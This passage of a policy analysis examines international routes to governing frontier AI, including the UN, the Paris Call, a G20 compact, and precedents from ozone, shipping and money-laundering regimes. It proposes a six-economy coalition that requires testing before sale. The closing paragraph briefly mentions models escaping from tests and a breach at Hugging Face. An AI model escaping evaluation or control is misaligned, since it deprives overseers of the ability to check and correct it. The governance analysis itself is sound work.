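The Security Council met the next day to hear from Altman, Amodei, Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue and Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs the Scientific Panel. OpenAI and Anthropic had called for an international watchdog, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog*. Altman asked the Council for common standards for measuring what models can do and a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio went further and called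 for licensing, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

The governments disagreed more than the speakers they had invited. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator and wanted each country to build its own expertise and share best practices. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks and emergency response mechanisms, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The accounts of the meeting mention no resolution. A European diplomat had said beforehand the main aim was to draw attention to the practical risks (The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*).

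### Agreements outside the UN

Governments were pursuing at least five other routes by the end of 2026.

| Route | Who is involved | Legal force | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | Signatories include the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States | Binds governments that ratify it, once it is in force | None |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies at first | None | None |
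| Technology stability board | Canada, which wants its allies to join | Recommendations, if it follows its financial model | Only through national regulators |
| EU plan for a global pact | The EU, with partners still to be found | Undecided | Undecided |
| Manchester Compact | The G20, which includes the United States and China | Probably a political commitment | None proposed |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members that is separate from the EU, has the only finished treaty among the five. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. The United States signed under President Biden, but a signature alone doesn't oblige a country to carry out the treaty. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. At the end of 2025, it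 still lacked those five ratifications.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI would put little pressure on a frontier developer, even once it is in force. It requires governments to ensure that public uses of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but lets each government decide how to deal with private companies. It also largely exempts research and development, as the EU's AI Act does. A conference of the member governments would review their reports but could not penalise them.

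The Paris Call for AI safety and security involves developers directly. In June, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, criticised the American export order as a "strictly nationalist" reaction to dangerous models, according to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*. On 9 November he brought governments and companies together to promise a common response. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

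The developers promised to disclose their models' known risks, admit qualified independent evaluators and maintain a way to shut the models down. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm (ABC Color, *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad*, 2026). Clearer liability might make it easier for victims in one country to sue a developer in another.

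The US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, reports that China, Google and Meta had not signed either, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards set or recognised by "competent national authorities". That promise adds little to EU law for a French company, while no US federal authority sets such standards for OpenAI and Anthropic.

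Canada's proposed technology stability board might help fill that gap. It would evaluate models before release to check that they behave as intended, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the board with his G7 counterparts in September. On 3 December he said the matter had become more urgent, but he would not confirm that the board would be created (Global News, 2026). The groups behind November's open letter to EU leaders also want the EU to support it, according to Uuk.

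The model is the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators to agree on standards, but has no legal power over any bank. In 2015, for example, it agreed that the largest banks should hold enough capital and long-term debt to absorb very heavy losses. American banks had to comply because the Federal Reserve turned the standard into a binding rule the following year. Other members did the same through their own regulators and then reviewed each other's progress.

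An AI board could agree on tests in the same way, and the European Commission could use them to enforce the AI Act. But the board would have no American equivalent of the Federal Reserve to work through, and state officials don't appear to have the power to test models. Canada's plan would therefore bind American developers at home only if Congress created a regulator or gave an existing one the power to adopt the board's standards.

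The EU is looking for a wider agreement. Uuk summarises a *Financial Times* report that Brussels hopes Trump's losses in the midterm elections will make a global pact more likely. Ursula von der Leyen said working with the new Congress offered a chance to discuss a pact but would take time. On 1 December, Hungary's technology minister urged the EU to speak with one voice and start negotiating an international agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Neither account describes a draft text.

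British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists his four principles: human control, transparency about risks and incidents, independent assessment of how companies manage risks, and public benefit. According to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026), his model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed on principles that each country then applied itself.

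Some British officials expect two stages, according to a Politico article relayed in Greek by Enikos. The first would be technical standards that companies could largely supervise themselves. The second would be a formal agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. Burnham told members of Parliament that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards. A member of his party called the approach a mess and said neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted.

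The G20 normally decides by consensus, but it can go ahead without its largest member. It adopted its declaration in Johannesburg in 2025 even though the United States stayed away, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. A Manchester Compact without the United States would leave out the home government of most frontier developers, but it could still give the other members a common set of tests to write into their own laws.

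### The Montreal Protocol

Some international agreements have used trade to influence countries that did not join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits ozone-damaging chemicals, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and electronics. From 1990, members had to stop importing these chemicals from non-members. Later, they also had to stop exporting the chemicals to non-members and importing non-members' products that contained them. A country that stayed out would lose both suppliers and customers unless it showed that it met the same limits. South Korea, a large exporter of electronics, joined in 1992.

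Every UN member has since joined, and the world has phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls. Trade restrictions were only part of the reason. Rich countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones comply, and manufacturers found substitutes.

Europe and its partners also have a large market to offer, but they lack two other conditions that helped the Montreal Protocol restrict ozone-depleting chemicals. The United States helped lead the ozone negotiations, but it opposes a global AI regulator. Customs officers could also identify a banned chemical or a refrigerator that contained it. The treaty told its members to consider restricting products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a banned solvent, and in 1993 they decided that this wasn't feasible. AI regulators have a similar problem, because a carelessly tested model can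 look the same to a customer as a well-tested one.

### Inspections of foreign ships

Port inspections let countries enforce safety rules on foreign ships without relying on the government that registered them. The country of registration has the main responsibility for a ship's safety, but some countries have registered thousands of ships and checked them poorly. In 1982, 14 European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports by common standards. Inspectors can detain a ship until its operator repairs serious defects, and authorities can ban ships they have detained repeatedly. Detention costs the operator money from the first day, whereas a fine can take years.

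Inspectors treat ships from countries that haven't ratified the relevant safety treaties no more leniently than other ships. In the European group, the share of inspections that ended in detention fell from more than 9% in 2000 to about 3% in 2019, although it has risen since. Better ships and changes in how inspectors chose which ships to inspect may account for some of the fall.

The system works on American ships too. The United States has not ratified the Maritime Labour Convention, which covers sailors' pay, rest and living conditions, but countries that have ratified it inspect American ships in their ports anyway. The US Coast Guard therefore offers shipowners a voluntary inspection and a certificate to show abroad, and American companies meet the standard so they can trade.

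Port inspection of ships is the closest precedent for AI, since most frontier developers want to serve foreign customers, just as shipowners want to use foreign ports. But a port inspector can board a ship, which has to dock to unload its cargo, whereas an AI evaluator needs the developer to provide access to the model. Customers can also get around a national ban through a foreign internet connection, though large businesses and public bodies would be less likely than individuals to take that risk.

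### The money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and publishes two lists of countries that fall short. The black list is for countries with the most serious failings, and the grey list is for those that have promised to fix theirs. The FATF can't fine anyone, but the lists are effective because banks elsewhere check payments to and from listed countries more carefully or drop customers there.

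Kida and Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that grey-listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Pakistan spent four years on the list and passed a series of laws before the FATF removed it in October 2022. The lists are better at getting countries to pass laws than at stopping money laundering, which remains widespread.

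AI developers also depend on intermediaries, such as cloud companies and app stores, that could refuse to carry a listed model. But the largest are American, as are many of the banks that make the FATF's lists so costly to ignore. The FATF has also been more lenient with its most powerful member. In 2016 it gave the United States its lowest rating because the country failed to identify the real owners of companies, but never put it on the grey list. An AI coalition would do better to list models or developers, because listing countries would mean confronting the United States.

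### A coalition that makes tests a condition of sale

A coalition could combine shared inspections, like those of ports, with trade limits like the Montreal Protocol's. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia, for example, could agree on one set of safety tests. A developer would submit a new model to a coalition-approved evaluator. If the model passed, the developer could sell it in all six markets. If not, each member would ban its sale under its own law and tell cloud companies and app stores not to offer it.

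Each member would need the legal power to do this. The AI Act doesn't require approval before release, but the Commission could accept the common tests as one way to meet Article 55. Britain would need a new law, and recent events suggest it would make a difference. In September, The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* relayed reports that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute could only ask for the model, but the coalition's rules would bar Anthropic from selling it in Britain without a test.

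The six economies had a combined GDP of about $33 trillion in 2024, compared with $29 trillion for the United States. GDP overstates their influence on developers, since Anthropic, for example, earned most of its 2025 revenue in the United States. But they would still offer developers a larger market than the EU alone. In the earlier example, a developer's profit in the EU was 10, compliance cost 2 and *D* was the cost of delaying a launch worldwide. Suppose that profit in the coalition's market is 20, and that a delay in those countries alone costs two fifths of *D* instead of one fifth.

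| | EU alone | Coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Profit at stake | 10 | 20 |
| If the developer can make a separate version, it complies worldwide only if *D* is below | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| If it can't make a separate version, it leaves the market if *D* is above | 8 | 18 |

If a developer can comply in only some countries, the coalition barely changes its choice to stay or leave. The coalition's larger market matters when a rule affects every version of the model, such as a requirement to protect the weights from theft. With the delay cost of 12 used earlier, the developer would leave the EU market if the EU imposed such a rule alone, but would stay in the coalition's market if all its members imposed it.

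Those figures hold only if one set of tests satisfies all six members. If each member ran its own set, at a cost of 2 per set, compliance would cost 12. The developer would then leave if *D* exceeded 8, the same threshold as with the EU alone, so the coalition would have gained nothing from its size.

Getting the countries to start together is difficult, because the first to require the tests would receive new models later than its neighbours. The Montreal Protocol solved this by taking effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it restricted, had ratified it. A coalition could likewise wait to require the tests until its members made up an agreed share of the market outside the United States and China.

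The coalition would also need to cope with a developer's refusal to sell. Uppsala University (2026) describes a proposal for mid-sized economies to pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive frontier models. Those models would give the coalition a substitute, as manufacturers had for ozone-depleting chemicals, but probably not for years. Until then, the coalition would have to rely on competition between developers, since any developer that refused to sell would lose customers to rivals that took the tests.

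### The objection from trade law

American developers could argue that the coalition's tests break the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Customers mostly use frontier models over the internet, so the WTO's agreement on services would probably apply. It requires each member to treat suppliers from all other members alike. A member must also generally treat foreign suppliers no worse than its own in sectors it has opened to foreign competition. The tests would be the same for everyone, but most of the companies delayed by them would be American. The tests would also cover how a developer works in California, where the coalition has no authority.

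The coalition could reply that Mistral and DeepSeek have to pass too, and that any qualified evaluator, including an American one, can run the tests. The agreement also allows measures necessary to protect public order or human life, provided a government doesn't discriminate arbitrarily in applying them. In 2005, the United States relied on the exception for public morals and public order to defend its ban on foreign online gambling services. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted the purpose but found that American law might still let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. A coalition that quietly exempted its own developers could lose for the same reason.

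The United States has also set conditions on how foreigners work, by refusing shrimp from countries whose fleets did not protect sea turtles. The Appellate Body ruled against the United States in 1998, partly because Washington had applied the rule too rigidly and had not negotiated seriously with all the countries affected. In 2001 it accepted a more flexible version that recognised other ways of protecting turtles. The case concerned goods rather than services, but it suggests that the coalition should offer to negotiate with Washington and accept American tests that are as demanding as its own.

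Some bilateral agreements are stricter. The 2019 US-Japan digital trade agreement bars either country from demanding a program's source code as a condition of sale, although a regulator may ask for it in a specific investigation or inspection. It is unclear whether a model's weights count as source code. Japan could reduce the legal risk by having evaluators use the model through an API, but they would learn less that way.

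A case at the WTO might never reach a final ruling, because the United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. The US government would be more likely to respond with tariffs or export controls. The coalition could agree in advance that no member would drop the tests in return for a separate deal.

A test before sale would still miss models that developers keep for their own use. A coalition could partly address this by approving the developer as well as the model, much as European port authorities consider a shipping company's record, not just the ship's, when they decide what to inspect. To sell anything in the six markets, a company would have to report when a model escapes from a test and let evaluators examine its internal models. That would cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face, but developers would have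 to give more access than they have so far.
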